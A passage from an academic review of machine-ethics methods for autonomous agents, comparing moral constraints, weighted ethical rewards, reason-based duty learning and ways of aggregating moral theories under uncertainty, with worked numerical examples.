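### The price of morality

Moral limits usually make a machine worse at its task. Svegliato and colleagues call this loss the price of morality and define it as the largest difference in value, across all states, between the best policy without the moral principle and the best policy with it.

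They measured this loss in value in a simulated city, where a car made three journeys on streets, county roads and highways with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. Pedestrian traffic on each road was light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2. After seeing the traffic, the car chose to drive at the limit or 10 mph above or below it. The reward depended only on time, so a car without a moral principle took the shortest route and always drove above the limit. The table shows the loss as a percentage of that car's value. This is roughly the percentage of extra time taken.

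| Principle | Setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command | Never above the limit | 14.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| Divine command | Also never at the limit in heavy traffic | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious exemplars | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
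| Virtue ethics | Exemplars who also avoid certain places | 40.9 | 94.4 | 30.3 |

The stricter version of divine command theory lowers the plan's expected utility by exactly the same amounts as virtue ethics with cautious exemplars. These exemplars drove at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic, and the stricter list of forbidden states allows nothing faster. The designer's choice of forbidden states and exemplars therefore mattered more here than the choice between the two moral theories.

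In the last row, the exemplars also avoided highways and two places with many students, which nearly doubled the cost of one journey. The price of morality does not measure how much danger the detour prevents, so we cannot judge from it alone whether the increase is excessive.

### Whose interests count

None of these three principles refers directly to the people the car might harm. A duty to stay in lane, for example, protects other motorists but may do little for cyclists or construction workers. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021) want designers to list everyone who counts, the "moral community", and to model the states each member might be in and how good each state is for them. This makes it harder to forget somebody, though it requires much more modelling.

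Nashed and colleagues use such models to state three further principles, each with a tolerance τ:

- Under the **Golden Rule**, an action must not reduce any member's expected value by more than τ.
- Under **act utilitarianism**, the total expected value for all members must be within τ of the highest total available.
- Under the **veil of ignorance**, which comes from John Rawls, the designer chooses facts to disregard, such as which lane a vehicle is in. Vehicles whose situations are otherwise the same must then have values within τ of each other.

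They tested the principles in a simulation where two lanes of traffic merge into one. Every vehicle loses one unit each time step until it merges. The car with the right of way can let another vehicle in or continue, and without a moral principle it always continues.

| Principle | Low tolerance | Higher tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Below 1.80: always lets others in | 1.80 to 3.80: depends on the situation; above that: always continues |
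| Golden Rule | Below 0.48: depends on the situation | Always continues |
| Veil of ignorance (lane disregarded) | Below 1.69: no permissible policy | Always continues |

When Nashed and colleagues added a chance of causing an accident, the Golden Rule permitted no policy for tolerances below 0.50. They consider this an advantage because it gives developers an opportunity to ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution. Act utilitarianism always permits some action, because at least one option has the highest total utility even if all of them are terrible.

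They describe the moral community in this test as the other vehicles. Taken literally, this leaves the car's own delay out of the utilitarian total, although a utilitarian would count its passengers too. The total also requires a common scale for different people's welfare. Nashed and colleagues suggest normalising the values of members whose scales are not comparable. But if everyone's values ran from 0 to 1, a driver who might lose two minutes would count as much as an ambulance patient who might die.

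### One reward for the task and another for ethics

Other designers keep ethics in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many added an ethical reward to the agent's other rewards, while others penalised unethical behaviour without rewarding ethical behaviour. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) adds an ethical reward and guarantees that it takes priority over the task.

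Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, sets out how the method works. The agent's environment is an MDP with a separate reward for each objective. R₀ rewards the task, R_N is negative when the agent violates a moral requirement, and R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. A policy is ethically optimal if it earns the highest possible expected total of R_N and R_E. The method combines the rewards into one,

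R₀ + w × (R_N + R_E)

and looks for a weight *w* at which every policy that maximises the combined reward is also ethically optimal.

Suppose that an agent has just three possible policies, with invented scores:

| Policy | Task | Ethics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 8 + 5w |
| C | 9 | 4 | 9 + 4w |

The agent chooses A if the weight is below 0.25, C if it is between 0.25 and 1, and B if it is above 1. Only B is ethically optimal, so the weight has to exceed 1. At exactly 1, B and C both score 13 and the agent might follow either, so the method requires every optimal policy to be ethical.

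A large enough weight exists when the states and actions are finite in number, because there are then only finitely many policies that choose one definite action in each state. To rank B above an alternative with a lower ethical score, the weight must exceed the task reward lost by choosing B divided by the ethical reward gained. This ratio is 2/5 = 0.4 for A and 1/1 = 1 for C. Any weight above the largest ratio, here 1, is enough.

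Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues guarantee a value-aligned agent only where value-aligned behaviour is possible. If every policy violates some moral requirement, a larger weight cannot change that. The guarantee also applies to the best policy for the combined reward. As Dargasz points out, an agent that learns by trial and error has to approximate that policy well enough to benefit from the guarantee.

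How accurately the agent must learn the values of its policies depends on the weight. The method uses the smallest sufficient weight, to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible. With a weight of 1.01, B scores 13.05 and C scores 13.04, so a very small error in the learned values would lead the agent to choose C. A larger weight would give more protection against such errors. The weight is also a poor measure of how important ethics is. If a fourth policy scored 10 for the task and 4.9 for ethics, the weight would have to exceed 2/0.1 = 20 for B to stay ahead, although the moral requirements had not changed.

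Above the threshold, the agent will give up any amount of task reward available in that environment for the slightest gain in ethical reward. This is reasonable for avoiding serious violations, but odd for praiseworthy actions, which most people consider good but optional. A delivery robot that earned ethical reward for each piece of litter it collected would deliver its parcel only if doing so did not reduce its reward from litter.

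The constraint method avoids this problem because the designer can require a satisfactory ethical score instead of the highest possible one. Requiring at least 4 selects C, and so does a weight between 0.25 and 1. If the requirement is 4.5, the best policy is to follow B half the time and C the other half, for average scores of 8.5 and 4.5. No weight makes this mixture the only best policy, because it ties with B and C at a weight of 1, and B or C scores higher at any other weight.

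### An agent that learns reasons

The weight settles conflicts between the task and ethics, but moral duties can also conflict with each other. In Dargasz's example, a robot has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. If it collides with someone on the bridge, it may push them into dangerous water. People also fall in by themselves and drown unless the robot rescues them. The duties conflict when someone is drowning and someone else is standing on the bridge in the robot's way.

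Suppose that pushing a person into the water has an ethical reward of −1 and a rescue has a reward of 1. If the robot goes at once, it is certain to save the drowning person but has a 0.5 probability of pushing the other one in, so the expected ethical reward is 0.5. If it waits for the bridge to clear, it has a 0.4 probability of arriving in time, so the expected reward is 0.4 and the robot goes at once. If pushing someone in had a reward of −2, going at once would have an expected reward of 0 and the robot would wait. The weight *w* does not affect this choice, because it multiplies the expected rewards of both options equally.

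Dargasz objects that such rewards settle moral conflicts implicitly and commit the designer to consequentialism, while a purely rule-based system commits the designer to deontology. Her alternative is an agent that acts on reasons, since people often make competent moral decisions without knowing which theory is correct. She uses the philosopher John Horty's logic of default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. One rule is "if there is a person on the bridge, do not push anyone off", and another is "if a person is drowning, rescue them". The agent applies its rules in four steps:

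1. It obtains the morally relevant facts from its environment and finds the rules that apply.
2. It checks whether it can fulfil all the resulting duties with the same action.
3. If it cannot, it follows the higher-ranked rule, or chooses at random if it has not learned a ranking.
4. It acts on the duties that remain.

The last step depends on the kind of duty. A duty such as not pushing anyone is a constraint. A "moral shield" removes the actions that are too likely to violate it, and the agent takes the best remaining action for its delivery. A duty such as rescuing someone is a goal, so the agent stops delivering and follows a separate policy trained for rescues.

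The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge", which can be a person, a group or a program. Suppose the agent is next to the person on the bridge, has not learned which duty ranks higher, and happens to choose the duty not to push. The shield removes the move onto the bridge, and the agent moves left towards its delivery point. The judge then tells the agent that it should have gone to the rescue because somebody was drowning. The agent now ranks the duty to rescue above the duty not to push, and next time it will go to the rescue, even if it might push the person off the bridge. Dargasz considers this arguably justifiable.

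The ranking ignores how many people are in danger and how likely each harm is. Dargasz acknowledges that people's intuitions about the bridge depend on such factors. A judge might approve of the rescue when a collision is unlikely to push anyone in, but not when it almost certainly would. The agent would then receive opposite corrections in two cases with the same two facts. As written, the learning procedure adds the new ranking without deleting the old one, so each rule would outrank and override the other, and the agent would recognise neither duty.

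The agent can also infer a conflict where there is none. It counts only the action chosen by its rescue policy as fulfilling the duty to rescue. Suppose there are two bridges, and the fastest way to the drowning person is over the occupied one. The rescue policy chooses that bridge and the shield forbids it, so the agent concludes that it cannot fulfil both duties. It does not consider the empty bridge, even if crossing there would take only one more step.

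Dargasz built a prototype, tested it in simulated bridge worlds, and compared it with the weighting method. She reports promising results, but also limitations in the architecture and implementation.

### Comparing the approaches

Svegliato and colleagues tested whether developers find constraints easier to use than rewards. Seven experts in planning and robotics each programmed the simulated car both ways, in random order. The car was allowed, at most once per journey on average, to drive above the speed limit in light traffic or at the limit in heavy traffic. It was never allowed to drive above the limit in heavy traffic. When the experts set duties, penalties and a tolerance, every resulting policy was optimal and used exactly the one permitted violation. When they changed the reward function, most policies either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. Setting the constraints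 took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing the reward function.

This is useful evidence that rewards are hard to set correctly, but the study was small and the task favoured constraints. The principle of prima facie duties expresses a limit on the average number of violations. The best policy under such a limit may also have to choose at random, as in the example of the two-minute road, and no reward function can make a random choice better than every definite one.

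Rewards can be made more transparent. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a separate reward for each virtue, so that developers can see the trade-offs and set minimum scores. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep task and ethics separate while they look for the weight, then combine them into the single reward the agent learns from. Dargasz's agent can produce the most natural explanation, such as "I stopped delivering because someone was drowning". But this explains only its choice of duty, because the neural network that chooses how to carry out the rescue produces no explanation for its route.

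Duties can still conflict under any of these approaches. Absolute prohibitions may leave no permissible policy, which is more likely if developers require the machine to satisfy several moral principles at once, as Svegliato and colleagues suggest for resolving disagreements between stakeholders. Penalties and weighted rewards always allow a comparison, but someone has to choose the numbers. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the weighting approach to agents that must respect several moral values at once. Dargasz's ranking doesn't need numerical weights for duties, so it cannot take account of how much is at stake on each side.

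The guarantees also depend on the model. Suppose a car may commit one violation per journey on average, and plans to drive at the limit on five roads even in heavy traffic. If each road has a 0.2 probability of heavy traffic in the model, the plan has one expected violation and satisfies the constraint. But if the true probability is 0.4, the car will commit two violations on average. A ban on driving above the limit avoids this weakness, because the car controls its own speed. The weighting method is sensitive to errors in the task rewards. If policy C really scored 9.5 for the task, an agent with a weight of 1.1 would choose it over B.

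An experiment by Nashed and colleagues shows how badly a poor model can affect the way a moral principle works in practice. When they removed the car's information about how its actions would affect the other vehicles, the car always continued under both act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule, whatever the tolerance, just as it had without any moral principle. When they instead removed its information about the other vehicles' current situations, the Golden Rule permitted no policy unless the tolerance was at least 60.

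This kind of planning requires the designer to know the transition probabilities and rewards. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) explains that otherwise the agent has to use reinforcement learning, and may cause harm before it has learned to avoid it. A shield can prevent some of this harm during training if it can already recognise dangerous actions.

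Dargasz's agent can learn its policies without a model of the environment, but it has to be given the morally relevant facts. In the simulation, labels indicate whether someone is drowning. A real robot would have to infer this from its sensors, and if it missed the person in the water, the rescue rule would not apply. The rules also cannot use a 30 per cent probability that someone is in the water. The hospital robot's filter has the same difficulty with a call that might be urgent.

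## Several moral theories in one Markov model

The developers in the previous section decide in advance which moral principle their machine will follow. Many developers would not be sure which to pick, and requiring several principles at once may leave no permissible policy. Philosophers use the term "moral uncertainty" for uncertainty about which moral theory is right, as distinct from uncertainty about what will happen. The agent in Cake or Death could resolve its uncertainty by asking its programmer. But no programmer can report whether utilitarianism is true, so a machine may have to act while several theories remain plausible.

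### Averaging the theories' scores

One response is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that this makes the choice depend on how finely one divides the theories. Suppose Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.6 and a theory that forbids the killing 0.4, so she kills. Then she notices that her utilitarianism was two slightly different versions, each with credence 0.3. The theory that forbids the killing now has the highest credence, so she must refrain, although both versions of utilitarianism still recommend the killing.

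Choosing the option that is most likely to be permissible avoids this problem but ignores how much is at stake. In another of the book's examples, Susan has a credence of 0.5 that chimpanzees' welfare matters morally. One option is permissible if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and a second option is the reverse. A third is slightly wrong either way. The third option has no chance of being permissible, yet it seems the sensible choice because it avoids any risk of a grave wrong.

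A rule that can recommend the third option is to maximise expected choice-worthiness. Each theory *t* gives every action a score W_t(a), its choice-worthiness, and the agent averages the scores using its credences c(t):

EC(a) = Σ_t c(t) × W_t(a)

If "slightly wrong" scores −1, "extremely wrong" −100 and "permissible" 0 on both views, Susan's third option has an expected choice-worthiness of −1 and the others have −50. Expected choice-worthiness uses the expected utility formula, with theories in place of outcomes. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend maximising it where the formula can be applied, which requires a difference of one unit to mean the same in every theory.

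### The problem of a common scale

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gives theory U a credence of 0.7 and theory D a credence of 0.3:

| | U (0.7) | D (0.3) | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Action B | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

The agent chooses A. Multiplying D's scores by ten changes neither D's ranking of the actions nor the choices it implies between gambles, but B now wins by 3 to 0.7. Any multiplier above 7/3 reverses the decision. As with the utilities of different people, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not determine which multiplier is right. With people, we can at least appeal to facts about how they feel. It is unclear what fact could establish how many broken promises, by the standards of one theory, are as bad as one death by the standards of another.

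In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) used the trolley case to demonstrate the problem, varying the number of people on the main track. The utilitarian score is minus the number of people hit. The deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes, so it is −1 for throwing the switch and 0 for doing nothing. With five people on the main track, an agent that maximises expected choice-worthiness throws the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2. If the deontological score for switching is −10 instead, the required credence rises to 0.71. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that neither deontological scale is more correct than the other.

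### A Markov model with no single reward

They looked for methods that do not need a common scale. Their starting point is an MDP without a reward function. In its place, each theory *i* has a choice-worthiness function W_i(s, a, s′), which scores every step, and a fixed credence C_i. The value of an action for theory *i* is the expected sum of its scores from then on:

Q_i(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ × W_i(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

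This expectation assumes that the agent will follow the compromise policy afterwards, even if theory *i* alone would recommend something else. Another of their trolley cases shows why this matters. The agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but it must first lie to a guard who protects him. The lie is morally neutral under the utilitarian theory and wrong under the deontological theory, though far less wrong than pushing the man.

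Ordinary Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, assumes that the best action for the theory in question will come next. It therefore gives lying a high utilitarian value, as if the push will follow. The agent lies, but the deontological theory prevails at the second step, so the agent leaves the man alone and saves nobody. Doing nothing would have been better by the deontological theory and no worse by the utilitarian one. When Ecoffet and Lehman calculated the values from the policy the agent would really follow, this outcome disappeared apart from rare errors in training.

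### Nash voting

Their first method treats the theories as voters with equal budgets. A separate learning program casts the votes for each theory, and every step of the decision goes as follows:

1. Each program gives every action a number of votes, which may be negative.
2. The agent multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
3. The size of each program's votes comes off its budget, which has to last for the rest of the episode.

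The programs learn by competing, each to maximise the total score of its own theory. Training aims at a Nash equilibrium, in which no program could raise its theory's score by changing only its own votes. The units of a theory's scores make no difference, because multiplying the scores by ten does not change which votes give the highest total.

Credence multiplies the votes rather than the budget, because otherwise dividing a theory could again change the result. Suppose a vote of size *v* uses *v*² of a theory's budget, so a budget of *b* gives √*b* votes. If each theory's budget equalled its credence, a deontological theory with credence 0.4 would get 0.63 votes and lose to a utilitarian theory with credence 0.6, which would get 0.77. If the deontological theory were split into two versions with credence 0.2 each, they would together get 2 × √0.2 = 0.89 votes and win.

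In the ordinary trolley case, the theory with the higher credence always determined the choice under Nash voting, whether two or ten people were on the main track. Each theory's program had only one decision to make, so it spent its whole budget on it, however little was at stake. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and did not know how many people the second would threaten, the programs saved some of their budget if the first decision was minor, and the number of people began to affect the choice.

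Nash voting also failed to compromise. In the "double" trolley case, the agent can push the large man, throw a switch that sends the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian theory favours pushing and the deontological theory favours doing nothing. If more than two people are on the main track, throwing the switch is the second choice of both theories, but Nash voting almost never selected it. A program trained against a known opponent can always force through its first choice if it has the higher credence. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the programs against opponents that the programs could not identify, the agent sometimes threw the switch. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry that a program might steer the agent into situations that are terrible for a rival theory, to make the rival use up its budget, but they did not test this.

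### Variance voting

In the second method, the votes have to reflect the theories' actual scores, so tactical voting is impossible. The agent takes theory *i*'s value for each action, subtracts the average over all available actions, and divides by a measure of how much that theory's values usually vary:

vote_i(s, a) = (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i

Here μ_i(s) is the average value of the actions in state *s*. To find σ_i, the agent calculates the variance of the action values in each state, averages these variances over the states it encounters, and takes the square root. It then weights the votes by credence and picks the action with the highest total.

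In the example of U and D, U votes 1 for A and −1 for B, and D votes the other way. A wins by 0.4 to −0.4 on either of D's scales, since multiplying the scores by ten also multiplies σ by ten. Variance voting can also find the compromise in the double trolley case. The table works this out for a single decision with six people on the main track, using Ecoffet and Lehman's scores:

| Action | Utilitarian score and vote | Deontological score and vote | Total at equal credence |
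|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1, vote 0.93 | −4, vote −1.37 | −0.22 |
| Throw the switch | −2, vote 0.46 | −1, vote 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Do nothing | −6, vote −1.39 | 0, vote 0.98 | −0.20 |

The agent throws the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is between about 0.24 and 0.79. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents showed the same pattern, throwing the switch when the credences were fairly close.

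Variance voting was also sensitive to the number of people in the ordinary trolley case, to a degree that depends on which other situations the agent expects. In a one-step version where the number of people on the main track is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, the range that Ecoffet and Lehman used, the agent needs a credence in utilitarianism above 0.84 to throw the switch for two people, 0.57 for five and 0.37 for ten. If the range were 1 to 100, it would need 0.93 to save the same five people, because σ for utilitarianism would be much larger. The higher threshold is hard to defend as a moral judgement, since the dilemma has not changed. It arises because variance voting uses a theory's typical stakes as its unit.

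### What the methods give up

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every deterministic voting system must lack at least one of three properties. Applied to moral theories, they are:

- no single theory, fixed in advance, always gets its way;
- if every theory prefers A to B, the agent does not choose B (Pareto efficiency);
- adding an option does not make the agent switch from A to B (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

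Variance voting lacks independence. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button to the ordinary trolley case, with a score of −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. Neither theory would press the button, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously thrown the switch. In a single decision with five people on the main track, the button raises the credence in the utilitarian theory needed to throw the switch from 0.5 to 0.89. The button increases the variance of the utilitarian scores so much that, after normalisation, the difference between one victim and five has little weight.

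A designer could delete options that every theory rejects. But as Ecoffet and Lehman point out, a third theory that favoured doomsday would bring that option back, however small its credence. Expected choice-worthiness, also in the table, has all three of Arrow's properties. It can have all three because it compares the theories' scores on a common scale, and Arrow's proof does not apply to methods that do this.

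| | Expected choice-worthiness | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the units of each theory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Takes the stakes into account | Yes | Not in a single decision | Yes |
| Can choose a compromise | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Pareto efficient | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Independent of irrelevant options | Yes | Probably | No |

The entries marked "probably" are conjectures, since Ecoffet and Lehman give no proof for them. Their experiments are also only qualitative. They trained each agent once, and when Nash voting failed to settle on a stable policy, as it often did, they published the result that looked to them most like an equilibrium. Variance voting was more stable, but they constructed an MDP in which their algorithm for it can never settle. The agent must choose between two branches, and planning to take either one changes the average variances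 so that the other wins the vote.

A further objection, which Gustafsson makes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, is that rules which avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse by every theory's standards. In an invented example, an agent has equal credence in three theories and faces three offers. Each offer is worth 1 to two of the theories and −3 to the third, with a different theory losing each time. If the agent normalises each decision separately, the values become 1 and −1, so the agent accepts every offer, with two theories in favour and one against. Each theory ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, whereas refusing all three offers would have given it 0.

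Ecoffet and Lehman's version avoids this trap. It uses one σ per theory for all the states the agent encounters, so the loss of 3 counts three times as much as a gain of 1, and the agent refuses each offer. This works only for decisions that the agent's model includes.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Even if a common scale exists, expected choice-worthiness faces the objection of fanaticism, which is that a theory with a tiny credence can determine the decision if its scores are large enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. A person lies unconscious in the right room. The left room has four residents, who are at home with probability 0.5. The utilitarian theory favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people. The deontological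 theory requires the robot to save the person it can see.

| | Utilitarian (0.99) | Deontological (0.01) | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it has 99 per cent credence in a theory on which it should not. With these scores, it would go right whenever its credence in the deontological theory was above about 1 in 9,000.

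Szabo and colleagues call a rule *k*-fanatical if, whatever the actions and the existing theories, one can add theories with a total credence of at most *k* that determine the ranking against the wishes of the rest. They prove that maximising expected choice-worthiness is fanatical for every *k*, however small. So is maximin, which picks the action whose worst score from any theory is highest and ignores credences altogether. They propose two alternatives:

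- The *k*-trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores for each action, up to a credence of *k* at each end, before averaging. It is not fanatical at *k* or below, but it is above *k*.
- The highest median picks the action with the best median score, weighted by credence. It is never fanatical.

Both rules send the robot to the left room (with *k* at 0.1 for the trimmed mean). However, the median ignores every other theory once one of them has a credence above 0.5. If a theory with a credence of 0.51 slightly favours an action that a theory with 0.49 condemns as a grave wrong, the median approves the action. Averaging was attractive because it avoids this kind of recklessness. Trimming instead makes the decision change abruptly. With *k* at 0.1, a deontological credence of 0.10 has no influence on the robot, while a credence of 0.11 sends it to the right room by −112 to −1,101. Szabo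 and colleagues suggest moderate trimming as a compromise, but don't specify how much.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what a credence represents. Szabo and colleagues mostly use it to mean the share of a society that supports a theory, and they object to fanaticism because it lets a small minority overrule everyone else. On that reading, limiting a minority's influence makes sense. If a credence is instead the probability that a theory is right, a small chance of a terrible wrong can be a good reason for caution. The care robot woke its patient whenever the probability of distress was above 1/21, and few people would call that fanatical. It is hard to know, though, whether a score like −10,000 measures anything. Szabo and colleagues describe theirs as a numerical stand-in for the force of an obligation, and the designer who chooses the number also determines how often the obligation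 prevails.

Nash and variance voting prevent a theory from gaining influence just because its numbers are bigger. Under variance voting, the utilitarian theory would win the robot's decision by 0.99 to 0.01. A theory can still gain influence by being indifferent in most decisions. Suppose one theory is indifferent in all but one of 10,000 equally common two-way decisions, while a rival has the same amount at stake in each. The first theory's σ is tiny compared with its stake in that one decision, so a credence of 0.01 is just enough for it to win there. This is more acceptable than ordinary fanaticism, since the theory has no influence on the other 9,999 decisions.

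Random choice is another way to give each theory fair influence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. They prefer a version based on proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Ecoffet and Lehman object to random voting in general. Suppose that a theory with a credence of 0.001 favours shutting down the internet forever. If the agent held a vote at every step, there would be a 63 per cent chance of a shutdown within 1,000 steps. A designer could also give some theories strict priority over others, as in the Multi-Moral MDP of *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), but then a lower-ranked theory affects the choice only when the higher-ranked ones rate the options equally.

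*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) avoids enormous scores by using probabilities. A language model considers the agent's situation from five perspectives: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. It divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions for each perspective. The method then combines the five sets of beliefs using Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of pooling evidence from several sources. The result becomes an extra reward for an agent that has already learned its task, and a penalty discourages the agent from straying too far from its original policy. In one test scenario, the agent has to find milk quickly in a room full of crying babies.

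Dubey and colleagues report that this improves consistency and reduces the need for handwritten ethical rewards. A perspective's belief in an action cannot exceed 1. This prevents any perspective from dominating through its stakes, but it also means that the belief cannot reflect that a decision is unusually grave. Under Dempster's rule, if two sources each assign a belief of 0.8 to an action and 0.2 to its only alternative, the combined belief in the action is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. That is reasonable for two independent witnesses, but five perspectives voiced by a single language model are not independent, and their agreement may only reflect the model's training.

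### Credences that depend on the situation

All of these methods hold the credences fixed while the agent acts, which Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue against in *Accounting for Context*. Designers often get credences from people's answers to simplified dilemmas, such as those in the Moral Machine, which leave out much that matters in practice. A robot with little time or computing power may predict consequences badly, which makes its utilitarian judgements less reliable. Rules can also fail in situations their writers did not foresee, as when a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance.

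Szabo and Modgil therefore give each theory a separate credence for each action. A contextual feature *g(a, t)*, between 0 and 1, says how far the situation allows one to rely on theory *t*'s judgement of action *a*. The simpler of their two adjustments multiplies the original credence by every relevant feature:

c_a(t) = α × g₁(a, t) × … × g_m(a, t) × c(t)

where α makes the results add up to 1. The other, more cautious adjustment replaces the product with the smallest of the numbers, so that a high value cannot make up for a low one.

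In their example, the firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin and the right room an unconscious patient. The utilitarian theory starts with a credence of 0.6 and the deontological one with 0.4. The robot predicts that the blockade will last, so the insulin would save more lives, but it lacks the resources to predict this well. The feature is therefore 0.1 for the utilitarian judgement of the left room and 1 for every other judgement. For the left room, multiplication changes the credences to 0.13 and 0.87, and the cautious adjustment changes them to 0.2 and 0.8. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

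Szabo and Modgil then give the left room a utilitarian score of 1 and a deontological score of 0, and the right room scores of 0 and 3. The right room wins by 1.2 to 0.2 with the cautious adjustment and by 1.2 to 0.6 without it, so the context does not change what the robot does. It would if the right room's deontological score were 1, because the left room would then win by 0.6 to 0.4 with fixed credences and lose by 0.2 to 0.4 with adjusted ones. These are worked examples, and Szabo and Modgil did not train or test an agent.

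They also prove that such adjustments can violate Pareto efficiency. Suppose the left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under act utilitarianism. Under a second theory, which uses rules where it has them and calculates consequences otherwise, they score 4 and 3. The second theory has a reliable rule about saving the patient, so its credence rises from 0.4 to 0.87 for the right room and stays at 0.4 for the left. The expected scores are 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 for the left room and 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right even though both theories rank the left room higher.

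Szabo and Modgil consider this acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower one overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The comparison explains the arithmetic but does not justify the decision. The right room wins here mainly because the theory that gives higher scores has most of the weight there. Adding 10 to both of act utilitarianism's scores changes none of its preferences, but the left room then wins by 8.2 to 3.9. If the credences were the same for every action, adding a constant to a theory's scores would never affect the choice. When credences differ between actions, the theories must therefore share a zero point as well as a unit.

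An unreliable prediction is also a poor reason to trust a moral theory less. Suppose the insulin would save ten people if the blockade lasted and nobody if it ended. A utilitarian robot should save the insulin if the probability that the blockade lasts is above 0.1. If its forecast were no better than a coin toss, it could use a probability of 0.5, and saving the insulin would still save five lives in expectation, compared with the patient's one. The adjusted credences count against saving the insulin whichever way the forecast is likely to be wrong, even if the robot has underestimated how many people need it. A robot with no time to estimate the probability might do better to follow a simple rule. A utilitarian can accept that, as Cloos did in separating the criterion of right action from the decision procedure, without becoming less confident in utilitarianism.

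## Choosing by hypothetical retrospection instead of expected utility

Ecoffet and Lehman's agents choose actions by a vote among moral theories, but they still rate each action by its expected score under each theory. In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2007) thinks this is the wrong way to handle risk. He asks people to imagine looking back on a decision after each possible outcome, and to choose an option they could defend in every case. Kolker and colleagues turned his procedure into a program, as an alternative to designs like the Utilibot that maximise expected utility.

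### The case against expected utility

One objection is that outcomes may not share a single scale. Kolker and colleagues take an example from Hansson's book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), in which someone can either have an apple or toss a coin and win a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads. The holiday is clearly worth more, but nobody can say how many times more, and a thousand apples are hardly better than a hundred. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, the 2025 sequel by the same group, gives a more serious example. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which most people would deny.

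Both examples count against adding up goods and harms, which expected utility does not require. A thousand apples need not have ten times the utility of a hundred, and a designer can score "ten people injured" at −50. The adding comes from utilitarianism, or from a Markov model that sums its rewards. Hansson concedes in a note that expected utility does not imply that a thousand deaths are a thousand times as bad as one, although risk analysts almost always assume it. The objection still has some force against the completeness axiom, because someone has to say what chance of a holiday is worth exactly one apple, and there may be no answer.

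Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, also disagree about what the scale should measure. Shulman (2009) lists many "free variables" of consequentialism on which people's intuitions conflict. The essay *machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* examines several definitions of the good and finds fulfilling preferences the most plausible.

Kolker and colleagues take three more criticisms of consequentialist theories from *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (Brundage, 2014): they ignore commitments to family and friends, favour the majority over the rights of a minority, and demand too much of individuals. Again, these are mainly objections to utilitarian utilities. A utility function can give extra weight to a daughter's welfare, or count a violated right as a bad outcome. But this reply has limits, since Richens and colleagues proved that no adjustment of the utilities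 can reliably make an agent avoid harm. Excessive demands could still be a problem for a robot's owner, even though the robot has no plans of its own to sacrifice. A care robot that maximised everyone's welfare might leave its patient to help in a busier ward.

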